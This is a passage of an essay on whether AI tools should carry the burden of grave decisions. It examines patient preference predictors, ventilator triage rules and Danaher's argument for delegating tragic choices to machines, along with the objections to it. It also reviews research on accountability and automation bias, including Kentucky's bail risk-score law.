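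Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two of Earp and colleagues' critics, doubted that a personalised predictor could soon overcome the technical problems, but they have since helped to build a simpler predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested three models on 1,811 Swiss people. One used demographic data, one used the kind of data found in medical records, and one added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether the person would want resuscitation better than the person's partner did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same Swiss survey, 63% wanted resuscitation, so the best model was only about seven points more accurate than guessing "yes" for everyone.

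Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 correctly predicted people's treatment choices about 70% of the time after seeing some of their other choices. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Models newer than GPT-4 may predict more accurately from the same answers. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype from the National University of Singapore. Agreement is easier to reach when most people want the same thing, as the Swiss answers about life-prolonging treatment show.

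These tests all compare predictions with what people say while they are well enough to answer. Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a man who never wakes up, and if he does recover, his illness may have changed what he wants. Even healthy people change their minds, so a prediction that was right when tested could be wrong months later. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to speak for them about end-of-life care, and nine revised at least one stated preference within five scenarios. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only about 70% of preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same over time, even among patients who had written them down.

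Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the personalised version. If the father wrote to an old friend about nursing homes, his son can read the letter, which keeps more of the context than a model trained on it. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model falls back on what similar people want, though its answer may sound like his own. The first objection is weaker when the son has twenty years of emails to read and the doctors need an answer by Friday. But a search tool that found the letter would solve that problem too, and the son could then judge for himself whether his father had meant it.

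### Does a prediction relieve the son or replace him?

The argument that predictions would relieve families rests on Wendler and Rid's finding that surrogates cope better when they know what the patient wanted. If uncertainty causes surrogates' guilt, a prediction should reduce that guilt. But a prediction that is right 70% of the time leaves plenty of uncertainty and sometimes adds to it.

Suppose the son's own guess has a 68% chance of being right, the program's has a 70% chance, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in about 57 cases out of 100, and when they agree they will be right 83% of the time. The son then has good reason to feel reassured. In the other 43 cases they will disagree, and the program will be right only 52% of the time, so the son will have learned almost nothing about his father's wishes. In practice both are probably more likely to be wrong about an unusual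 patient, so their agreement would be somewhat less reliable than this.

Howard and colleagues saw the same danger when they interviewed 26 experienced surrogates. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One woman, deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, thought other people's contributions to the tool might reassure a surrogate that "you're not alone in this mess". But several said they wouldn't need it because they already knew what the patient wanted. Given the accuracy figures, their confidence may be misplaced, but it probably protects them. A prediction that disagreed with them could therefore help the patient but hurt the surrogate.

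Nearly all of the 26 also wanted the surrogate to decide whether and how to use the tool. Patients seem to see this differently. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 79% would want a predictor used if an accident left them unable to decide. According to Howard and colleagues, most patients want their families to decide for them, but they care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress. The father might therefore insist on the program even if it made his son's nights worse.

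How much of the burden a predictor removes depends on the authority a hospital gives it. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe three roles that Rid and Wendler envisaged. As a discussion aid, the predictor gives the doctor and the son something to talk about, but the son still has to judge. As a weak default, it settles the matter unless he objects. As a strong default, it settles the matter unless he can show a compelling reason to think the prediction conflicts with his father's values. The strong default relieves the son of most of the judging, but he may have to argue against a statistical prediction to save his father's life. Howard and colleagues favour the weak default because it lets uncertain surrogates follow the prediction and confident ones reject it.

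A prediction meant as a weak default may come to carry more weight. Courts have ranked substituted judgement above best interests, and Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the concern that doctors would therefore feel bound by a prediction even when the family disagreed. Refolo and colleagues also found concern that predictors would give doctors more power and families less.

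Doctors are wary of such tools. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 400 German anaesthetists and internists, most of whom named possible benefits and risks in their own words. The most common hopes were faster decisions (122 doctors) and more objectivity (88). The most common fears were dehumanised decisions (146), doctors relying too much on the tool (55) and wrong predictions (46). One doctor wrote that people would assume the program was responsible and stop thinking about the patient. Another pointed out that patients are entitled to be irrational. Doctors who found ethically hard situations stressful were slightly keener on the predictor, but the correlation (0.10) was too weak to show much about whether strain drives people towards such tools.

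The doctors viewed ethics consultation more favorably than a predictor of patients' wishes. In a consultation, trained colleagues discuss a case with staff and family. One doctor valued it because everyone has to pause and ask whether the treatment is doing any good. Doctors most often named speed as the predictor's benefit, but that speed would remove the pause.

### Reporting a wish and recommending a treatment

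Families can also get relief without AI. Braun, Naik and McCullough (2009), in *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making*, argue that many surrogates do not decide anything. They describe Mr H, who had the nerve disease amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and repeatedly refused a ventilator over seven years. When he became delirious, his doctor turned to his wife, who said that he had told her his wishes many times and that she was carrying them out. Braun and colleagues think doctors should tell such relatives that they are reporting the patient's decision, and then recommend the treatment that follows from it.

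Mr H had already weighed the choice himself, so his wife didn't have to, and she felt less distress as a result. If anyone had asked her for reasons, she would have given his. Her relief didn't depend on anyone hiding anything from her.

The husband of another patient, Mrs F, was in a much harder position. She had advanced lung cancer, had been on a ventilator for ten days, and had never discussed medical care with him. When the doctors asked whether to continue, he told them to do everything. Braun and colleagues read such requests as a way of coping with an unbearable choice. They advise doctors to treat such a request first as a call for help, to talk through the goals of treatment, and to recommend limiting treatment when that would be in the patient's interests.

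When a doctor makes a recommendation, the family still takes part in the decision, but the doctor shares the judgment and the responsibility. Most families seem to want that. In *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, a Japanese survey of 60 relatives, 43% wanted to decide equally with the doctor. Another 27% wanted to decide after hearing the doctor's opinion, and 25% wanted the doctor to decide after hearing theirs. Only one person wanted to decide alone.

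The son's case falls between those of Mr H's wife and Mrs F's husband, because his father's remarks about the nursing home and his granddaughter suggest opposite wishes. A predictor tempts the son to turn these remarks into a report of what his father wanted. "The program says Dad would have refused" sounds much like "Dad told me he would refuse" and might bring similar relief, but his father never refused. Funer and Hempeler use Buchanan and Brock's work to explain the difference. A patient who writes an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments he would accept, exercises his right to decide and leaves evidence of his preferences, whereas a prediction can only be evidence.

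Funer and Hempeler would therefore put as much effort into helping people record their wishes while they still can. Two other scholars propose that a predictor draft the directive and the patient correct and approve it, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. The father would then have done the unpleasant work of weighing the choice himself some years earlier, and his son could truthfully say that he was reporting his father's decision.

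### When the family and the doctors disagree

Some families want treatment that doctors consider futile, meaning that it has almost no chance of working or that the life it would preserve is not worth the treatment. Prince and colleagues think AI could help settle such disputes in two ways. A preference predictor would address the possibility that relatives are asking for something the patient would have refused. Another program would list what the family and doctors agree and disagree about, so that they stop arguing over factual mistakes. This second program would leave them to make the judgment and answer for it.

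Neither tool can determine how small a chance is too small. The 8% estimate for the father doesn't make his treatment futile, and patients may reasonably want treatment with a much lower chance of success when the alternative is certain death. Estimates can also reinforce themselves. If doctors withdraw treatment as futile and the patients die, a program that learns from those deaths will predict even worse survival for the next patient like them.

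Prince and colleagues also report that doctors sometimes tell families that treatment is futile when their real reason is that it costs too much or uses scarce resources. This resembles what the doctors told the Cornell students, that there was nothing else to be done. The son might find a program's low number easier to accept than a doctor's opinion, and might sleep better believing that nobody had a choice. But if the real reason was that the ward needed his father's bed, somebody did have a choice, and the son would not know to ask about it.

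## Ventilator triage and the argument for handing tragic choices to machines

The father's wishes can't settle who gets his ventilator if another patient needs it. In early 2020, hospitals feared that covid-19 would leave them with too few ventilators. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found that by May, 26 American states had public plans for deciding who would get one. Fifteen recommended moving the decision from the bedside doctor to a triage committee, which might include critical-care doctors, senior nurses and medical ethicists. The other 11 did not discuss who should decide.

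The states gave three reasons for using committees. People who weren't treating any of the patients could be more objective. They would also have no prior commitment to any one patient, whereas the father's doctor has spent three weeks trying to keep him alive. And a committee would spare her some moral distress, the strain of doing something that feels like betraying her patient. According to *Ethics Education in COVID-19*, some medical students who worked through a ventilator shortage as an exercise also wanted to spare the treating doctor the "burden of guilt", and they proposed a committee and automatic risk scores.

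Committees also changed what counted as a good decision. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, an account of San Diego County's triage teams, describes a shift from considering each patient individually to saving as many people as possible. Committee members still had to answer for their decisions, but mainly for whether they had followed the rules. *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge* describes a workflow in which an audit and an appeals process check triage officers' decisions, while agreed national standards help protect the officers if they are sued.

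### How a patient got a score

Most of the state plans ranked patients with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which gives up to four points for trouble in each of six areas (lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure). Scores run from 0 (best) to 24 (worst). Patients with low scores had a better chance of surviving and got higher priority.

Patients who got a ventilator could still lose it. Twenty-two of the 26 states discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, though Colorado would consider this only after 14 to 21 days. Under a protocol described in *COVID-19 Pandemic and Its Impact on Neurosurgery Practice in Malaysia*, doctors reassessed patients after 48 and 120 hours. Patients who were improving kept the ventilator until the next assessment, and those who no longer met the criteria lost it.

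Many plans also took other illnesses into account. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of several American and Canadian plans. Some added four points to a patient's triage score for a severe long-term illness and two for a less severe one. Others put certain patients last in line for a ventilator. The Canadian plan did this to frail people aged 80 or over, so the rule would not have applied to the 78-year-old father. The Pennsylvania plan added points for end-stage kidney disease only in patients over 75, so he would have received them if he had the disease.

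These differences could decide who lived. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and an underlying condition likely to kill him within a year, a description that might well fit the father. That patient would have had high priority in New York but only intermediate priority in neighbouring Pennsylvania. Some states excluded people on dialysis, who can live for years and may be eligible for a transplant. No state reported checking whether its rules predicted survival or explained how it would monitor their use.

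*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applies two sets of rules to the records of critically ill patients without covid. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9%, and the two groups contained substantially different people. Both put a slightly higher percentage of non-White patients in the lowest group. Patients in the lowest groups had spent only two or three days on a ventilator, so turning them away would have freed each machine only briefly.

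Nobody can ethically test on real patients whether any of these plans saves more lives than serving patients in order of arrival. Walsh and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the records of 2,365 people who were on ventilators in a New York hospital system in spring 2020. It starts rationing once 250 of the system's 263 ventilators are in use, and it compares eight strategies, including a lottery. They published the method in May 2026 and are publishing the results separately. The comparison will depend on some rough assumptions, for example that nearly everyone who loses a ventilator dies.

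### What the work was like

In Washington State, 41 clinicians and ethicists served on triage teams in 12 simulations between December 2020 and February 2021. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022) observed them and interviewed 21 for *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*. Each team read short, anonymous patient summaries and put every patient into one of five categories by their chance of leaving hospital alive. The teams weren't told how many ventilators there were.

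The participants liked the idea of protecting the bedside doctors but expected the work to distress the people who took it over. One ethicist compared it to battlefield triage and called it "haunting". Knowing that the team was only one part of a larger process helped. A critical-care doctor said that estimating someone's chance of survival was "something we do all the time" and that the rationing happened in the next step. This was accurate, but so was the San Quentin guard's statement that strapping down legs did not make him the executioner. Butler and colleagues list the team's shared responsibility among the things that may ease distress, but this is the same diffusion of responsibility that kept Darley and Latané's students in their rooms.

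Discomfort also affected how the teams sorted patients. When they were unsure, they tended to choose the more hopeful category, and one doctor said he would rather overestimate someone's chances than underestimate them. That instinct is kind in ordinary care, but in a shortage it may just leave the choice to a tie-break. Suppose ten patients need five ventilators, and the team's honest estimates put five of them in the top category. If the team also moves up three doubtful patients, eight people compete for five machines, and a random draw has to decide who gets one. Yet an emergency physician in the study objected to random draws, saying the decision was important enough to need humans.

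The teams became faster with practice and spent less time imagining the person behind the summary. One emergency physician described the later decisions as "clearer, but also colder". The change was partly good, because early on team members had drawn on personal anecdotes, such as having a mother aged 80. Another emergency physician said that knowing "I wrestled with it" would make it easier to sleep, and thought the struggle honoured the patient in a way that following an algorithm could not. A participant in the same simulations said a computer could simply do the work, but "we have chosen specifically not to".

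These were simulations, and no one has measured whether committees spared bedside doctors any distress in real triage. A committee would also leave open who has the hardest conversation, the one with the family. Piscitello and colleagues found that the states rarely explained how to discuss the loss of a ventilator with a family. If the father's doctor still has to tell the son, she faces the conversation she was dreading even though the committee made the judgement.

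### Danaher's argument

A committee moves the burden from one group of people to another, whereas Danaher proposes moving some of it to a machine, which would not feel it, and accepting that nobody may then be responsible for the result. His argument has four steps.

Danaher first claims that some choices really are tragic, and ventilator triage is one of his leading examples. One objection is that a doctor can't have a duty to do the impossible, so if she can save only one of two patients, she never had a duty to save both. Drawing on the philosopher Lisa Tessman, Danaher replies that people have many values that can't be measured on a single scale, and that no person can stand in for another, so saving the 50-year-old does nothing for the 80-year-old. He adds that even if this philosophy were wrong, the problem would remain as long as people were unsure, because a doctor who can't tell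 whether she weighed the two lives correctly will go on wondering.

Danaher next describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. They may persuade themselves that there was no conflict, as when someone who cares about the climate avoids thinking about the flights they take. He calls this illusionism. It is dishonest, but it spares people distress and lets them carry on. They may delegate the choice to someone else. For example, two farmers who can't agree on a fair way to divide a field can go to an arbitrator and accept the verdict. Or they may make the choice themselves and live with it, which he calls responsibilisation. This takes courage and builds character, but it also exposes people to blame for choices that had no right answer.

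The third step is that delegating to other people can concentrate the burden on a few. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A triage committee is in a similar position. He assumes that current machines don't suffer, so delegating to one relieves people of the burden without passing it to someone else.

Danaher concludes that people should welcome some responsibility gaps. If the hospital still expects somebody to answer for the machine's choice, that person will carry the burden again. He therefore thinks people should agree beforehand that the choice isn't theirs to bear, rather than just promise not to blame anyone afterwards.

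In a review for Jotwell, the law scholar Rebecca Crootof suggests that similar arguments could apply to drone operators and to people who check police body-camera footage. But these jobs may be distressing for different reasons. A content moderator suffers largely from what she has to watch, even when the decision is easy. A machine could spare her that without creating a responsibility gap, since the company could still answer for what it removed. Crootof now finds the question harder than she had thought, but she expects to keep arguing for closing such gaps.

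Danaher limits his claim to tragic choices, and to machines that people have good reason to consider reliable and that engage with the moral trade-offs involved. He acknowledges the risk to people's own moral judgement, and accepts that the argument would fail for any future machine that could feel the distress itself. However, the limit to tragic choices excludes less than it seems to. If a choice is tragic whenever no person can stand in for another, almost every decision about who gets a scarce treatment will qualify.

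### Four objections

#### A lottery would do

If the aim is to relieve people of choosing, a hospital could draw lots. Danaher discusses Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, who defend lotteries in law when both sides have equally weighty claims and time is short. If three sailors are in a raft that can carry only two, drawing lots is quick and makes no judgement about whose life is worth more. Walsh and colleagues note that some people also favour lotteries for ventilators because everyone gets the same chance.

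Danaher is happy to use lotteries when claims are evenly balanced, and points out that computers are good at running them. In other cases, he wants a method that weighs the considerations. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator and will die without it. One would have an 80% chance of surviving with it and the other a 20% chance. Giving it to the first saves a life 80% of the time, while tossing a coin does so 50% of the time. If their chances were 52% and 48%, tossing a coin would lower the chance of saving a life by only two percentage points.

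A lottery works best when the options are most evenly matched, which is also when a doctor has the least basis for choosing and the most reason to want relief from the choice. The cases left for machines are those where one option is better on balance. A doctor can defend her choice more easily in those cases, though Danaher would say that the patient she turned down still had a claim on her.

#### The person who delegates stays responsible

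The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task keep all of their responsibility for the outcome. Danaher illustrates this with a hospital management team that lets a machine decide how much to spend on different treatments. If the managers had set the budget themselves, they would be responsible for it, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that.

Danaher agrees that the managers are responsible for deciding to delegate. But he thinks that decision can be blameless even if the resulting budget is controversial, just as the farmers can be right to go to an arbitrator whatever the verdict. He also thinks that people who understand how tragic such choices are should be slower to blame anyone. And he says that arguably nobody should have been responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice anyway, so the machine doesn't remove any responsibility that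 ought to exist.

The farmers' case is less helpful than it looks, because an arbitrator can give reasons, and somebody can complain if he took a bribe. Danaher's last reply also leaves it unclear why a machine is needed. If it is unfair to blame people for tragic choices, a hospital could tell its committee so and leave the choice with them. Danaher answers that habits of blame run deep and that machines might be disruptive enough to break them. The Zurich experiments give some reason to doubt this, because handing a choice to a computerised die shifted less blame away from the decision-maker than handing it to a person did.

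Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, defends a more radical version of Danaher's position. Gogoshin thinks that blaming and praising people is a deeply flawed practice, that researchers have documented its harms, and that society can pursue its real benefits in other ways. Most writers on responsibility gaps assume instead that the practice does more good than harm. On Gogoshin's view, little of value is lost when a machine that nobody can blame makes the choice. But even a hospital that had given up blame would need someone who could tell the son why his father lost the ventilator.

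#### Machines can launder decisions

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility for a result by handing the decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target antisemitic users. The company promised to change but blamed the system's complexity, even though it had chosen to automate its advertising and made money from it.

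Danaher replies that responsibility laundering is not a problem in truly tragic choices, because nobody should have to bear responsibility for them. He accepts that people could falsely call a choice tragic to escape blame, so he wants them to ask publicly, before delegating, whether the choice really is tragic and whether delegating is worth the loss of human agency. He suggests that if something still goes badly wrong, social insurance could compensate the people harmed without anyone being liable.

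These questions would not catch every case. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients faces a tragic choice, even if the shortage exists only because managers cancelled an order the year before. A machine could choose perfectly between the patients and get all the attention, while nobody asked about the cancelled order. Gogoshin makes the related point that the people and agendas behind an AI system matter more than how opaque it is. The review before delegation should therefore also cover how the shortage came about and who could have prevented it.

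#### Machines make the trade-offs harder to ignore

The last objection is that machines may add to the burden. A judge can balance two ideas of fairness without deciding exactly how much each one counts, but a programmer has to specify the weights. Researchers have shown that a risk score generally can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose. The ventilator plans made this kind of choice visible too, because once a state had written that a severe illness adds four points, officials had to defend that number.

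Danaher grants that designers can build systems that expose trade-offs. They can also build systems that combine many factors without showing how, and he thinks this opacity is sometimes an advantage because it preserves people's relief from the moral burden of choosing.

This is the weakest of his replies. He had said that people should delegate only when they are confident that a system engages with the moral trade-offs, which is hard when nobody can see how it makes them. Testing the system on many cases would help, but the testers would then have to judge whether it had chosen well, which is the burden it was supposed to remove. Opacity would also harm patients. States had published their exclusion of people on dialysis, so critics could object to it. In an opaque ranking, the same exclusion might have looked like a run of bad luck.

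### Does somebody have to bear the weight?

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that people lose something when a machine makes a grave choice, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as persons. She argues that someone about to lose a life-saving treatment deserves to have the decision made and communicated by a person who understands what it will mean for his life. In her view, the father's doctor doesn't show him respect if she just tells the son that the program put his father in the lowest group. The doctor has to consider the recommendation and adopt it as her own, so that she can tell the son that she made the decision and why.

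She separates this from the usual worry about responsibility gaps, that nobody will answer for a mistake, because her concern remains even when there is no mistake. Doctors already have duties to their patients, as judges do to the defendants in front of them. A machine can't take over those duties because it has no such relationship and no sense of what is at stake.

She overreaches when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case" and that people deserve a judgement about themselves, not about others who resemble them. A doctor who estimates the father's chances from experience is also generalising from other patients, and the 8% figure is useful to the son. She could more defensibly say that the figure leaves out most of what matters about the father, including what he said about nursing homes.

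Her other argument is that people who apply rules to real cases keep asking whether the rules are right. The law professor Norman Spaulding makes this point about law, which people in a free society can always question. A triage officer who had to turn away a dialysis patient with years to live might start to doubt the exclusion, whereas a program would apply it unchanged to the next patient. Unlike the argument from respect, this one is about the quality of decisions, and researchers could test it by checking whether hospitals revise bad rules sooner when people apply them in person.

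#### Aids that only advise

Most of Susienka's argument is about machines that make the decision, but she also objects to pushing doctors and judges hard to rely on AI. By her standard, a decision aid is acceptable if doctors take its advice seriously, test it against what they know and make the conclusion their own. An outsider couldn't easily tell this from rubber-stamping, since doctors sign the same form either way. Susienka doubts that people who can overrule a machine would often do so, because of the psychological and institutional pressure to agree. She worries that they would mainly be there to absorb blame, as a "moral crumple zone". She therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and leaves the public to debate which ones.

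Susienka allows exceptions. Using AI might be the best option when the alternative is a long delay, and someone from a group that courts have treated unfairly might reasonably prefer an AI judge. Danaher also wants each case considered separately, so the two could agree about many hospitals. Their main disagreement is about the doctor's distress, which Danaher sees mainly as a harm to reduce. Susienka thinks a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". Even so, a doctor could meet most of her standard without sleeping badly for months, because it mainly requires the doctor to understand the decision, adopt it and explain it in person.

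#### What this asks of a committee

Susienka doesn't discuss triage committees, but she argues that respect also fails when a group shares the weight so widely that no one in it acknowledges carrying any. A committee that reads anonymous summaries, sorts them into five categories and never learns who got a ventilator comes uncomfortably close to this. The members in Washington State who felt personally responsible were resisting this design even as they followed it.

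To satisfy Susienka, a hospital could name one committee member to adopt each decision and meet the family. That member would bear some of the distress the committee was meant to remove, but wouldn't have spent three weeks treating the patient. Her view is harder to reconcile with impartiality. The summaries were anonymous to keep out bias, and a member who knew that the father hoped to see his granddaughter finish school might rank him above a patient whose hopes nobody had recorded. Ranking patients anonymously and meeting the family afterwards would protect both patients from this bias. Someone could then explain the decision to the father's son, but nobody would have considered the father as a particular person when making it.

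### What the public wants

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people in total. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on, and readers rate their approval of the decision on a seven-point scale. When the doctor turned it off, approval was lower for the robot than for the human, by 0.76 points among English speakers and 0.52 among Czech readers. Approval of keeping it on did not differ significantly between the two doctors.

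Limiting the AI to advice did not remove the gap in approval. In two further experiments, one agent recommended turning off the ventilator and another reviewed the recommendation and decided. People approved most when both were human, and less when an AI made the recommendation, even if a human doctor made the decision. This is awkward for hospitals, since keeping a person in charge is the usual way to make such systems acceptable.

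The detailed results don't quite support the claim in the paper's abstract that the gap disappeared when doctors actively ended a patient's life. In that experiment, a conscious, dying patient asked for help in one of four ways. The gap was not significant only when the doctor removed a respirator. In the other three scenarios, including one where the doctor gave drugs to end the patient's life, people still approved more of the human. Laakasuo and colleagues call the series exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

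Competence seems to explain part of the gap. When readers learned that both doctors were excellent at their jobs, they approved about equally of the human and the robot turning off life support, though they now preferred the human when the decision was to keep it on. In a final experiment with only AI doctors, people slightly preferred a system that could explain its decision, but about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy made up for the lack of an explanation. If people objected only for Susienka's reason, they shouldn't have accepted a better machine so easily. But they were judging a stranger in a story, and the son might care more about who spoke to him.

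People sound more conflicted when they have to choose between patients themselves. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. In one comparison, the first patient had a child to support but would gain ten years of life, and the second had no dependants but would gain twenty. Twelve chose the first, and one of them added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." During the interview, four participants changed their minds about what mattered, in some cases because the interviewer had asked for their reasons. A program trained on their first answers would have learned opinions they no longer held by the end of the interview.

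Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight. One feared that an AI would overlook the value of a person's life. Another came close to making Danaher's argument, saying that if the computer weighed the criteria fairly, "I can trust that computer's answer and not feel guilty." But the same participant also wanted people to oversee the AI, and those people would presumably need help with their own guilt.

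## Bail and immigration tools that require written reasons

A hospital could try to tell careful review from rubber-stamping with a justification requirement, a rule that the decider must state reasons. Some rules require reasons for every decision, and others only when the decider departs from the advice. A 2011 Kentucky bail law required them only for departures, and the British Home Office reportedly does the same with one of its immigration tools.

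Having to write a reason can make people do some of the judging themselves again, because they first have to find a reason. Before the father's doctor can write that her patient would not have accepted life in a nursing home, she has to ask someone what he said about it. Writing can also make it harder to act on a bad reason, much as people in the die-roll experiments cheated less when they had to spell out the lie. A doctor who partly wants to free a bed would have to write that or write something false. But if the form accepts "8% chance of survival" as a reason, she can copy it from the screen without judging anything.

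### When having to explain yourself helps

In 1983 Philip Tetlock published an experiment in which people read the evidence in an invented murder case. Some read the evidence against the defendant first, and others read the evidence in his favour first. People who did not expect to justify their opinion were swayed more by whatever they had read first, but people who knew beforehand that they would have to justify it were not. Those who found out only after reading the evidence were as biased as those who never had to justify their opinion.

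Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they should not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions.

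A decider who knows what her audience thinks will find it easiest to agree with them, while one who doesn't know has to prepare for several objections and may discover that one of them is right. Once she has committed herself, she has to find arguments for what she did instead. Psychologists call this defensive bolstering, and it can make her more certain without making her better informed.

Expecting to be questioned can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from the hours they spent studying, and sometimes added irrelevant facts. People who expected to justify their predictions let these facts influence them more, perhaps because a longer list of considerations feels easier to defend. Hall's 2015 review cites work that links accountability to stronger age stereotyping. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff at several advertising agencies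 took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability nearly always changes decisions but doesn't always improve them.

A standing rule that officials must explain their decisions meets the condition about timing, because they know about it before they open a file. But if the rule applies only when they disagree with the tool, they also know beforehand that they won't have to explain agreeing with it.

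### Students and pilots in simulators

The best evidence about accountability and machines comes from simulated flights. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick first measured how well people check an automated aid. Aviation Today (2000) reported that they gave 80 student volunteers a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an aid. All the students had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

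The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the experiment that Cummings cites. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than students who didn't. Accountability for something narrower, such as response speed, did not help, which matters for offices that hold staff to account mainly for how many cases they clear.

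Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested 25 airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits in scenarios where the automation failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But those who said they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already found that people who felt accountable performed better.

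The pilots' result may mean that feeling accountable makes pilots check, or that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. With only 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the instructions. A rule may do less for professionals than for students, since airline pilots already know that people will ask questions after a crash. Wilkins points out in an Arizona State University thesis that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear how far its findings apply to people working with automation.

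### Kentucky's bail law

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a pretrial officer works out a risk score from facts such as missed court dates. The officer presents the case to a judge, usually by telephone, and the judge sets the terms of release within a few minutes. Before 2011, judges could ignore the scores. According to Alex Albright's 2019 slides, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, House Bill 463 then required judges to consider them. The law also made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. A judge could still demand cash, but had to give a reason.

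Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges set bail quite differently once the law took effect, but the number of people released rose only a little. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, compared with the 37 points it would have risen if judges had always followed the default. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial increased along with releases.

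More than half of that small gain had gone by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020), as judges gradually returned to their old habits. The state also changed its scoring tool in 2013, which makes the later years harder to interpret. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them. Judges' written reasons could be short and were addressed to no one in particular. By Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, that is about the weakest accountability a law could create.

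Judges' overrides differed by race. Albright found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to demand cash from Black defendants than from white ones. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read the moderate label as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. A judge who gave "flight risk" as the reason in both kinds of case would have complied with the law, and the pattern would be visible only in a comparison of thousands of files.

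Stevenson's analysis of race is less clear-cut. Judges in rural counties, where most residents are white, changed their practice more than judges in cities. Once she allowed for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. Her finding and Albright's can both be true, because Albright looked at the terms judges set at the first decision and Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail. A defendant who can borrow the bail money gets out whether or not a judge requires bail, but has to pay to borrow it.

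The law changed the default, the status of the scores and the duty to give reasons on the same day, so nobody can isolate the effect of requiring reasons. The small overall change does suggest that giving a brief explanation takes a judge very little effort, so judges could depart from the default thousands of times.

#### Cover for lenient judges

Albright later separated two ways a recommendation might affect a judge. It might change the judge's prediction of what the defendant will do, or it might change the consequences the judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases a man on her own initiative and he commits a violent crime, the newspapers will blame her. If the state's guidance favoured his release, she can cite that guidance in her defence.

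Kentucky offered a way to tell these explanations apart. According to the Minneapolis Fed's account of the research, the state had scored defendants' risk by formula since 1976, so judges already had the scores when the recommendations arrived in 2011. If judges cared only about predictions, adding a recommendation should have changed nothing. If the recommendation protected them from blame, they should have become more lenient with the lower-risk defendants it covered. Judges did become more lenient with these defendants. In cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by about 40%.

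The test has a weakness, because judges who had never looked at the optional scores may have gained new information as well as protection from blame. But comparing cases close to the boundary limits this problem, since defendants on either side of it pose nearly the same risk.

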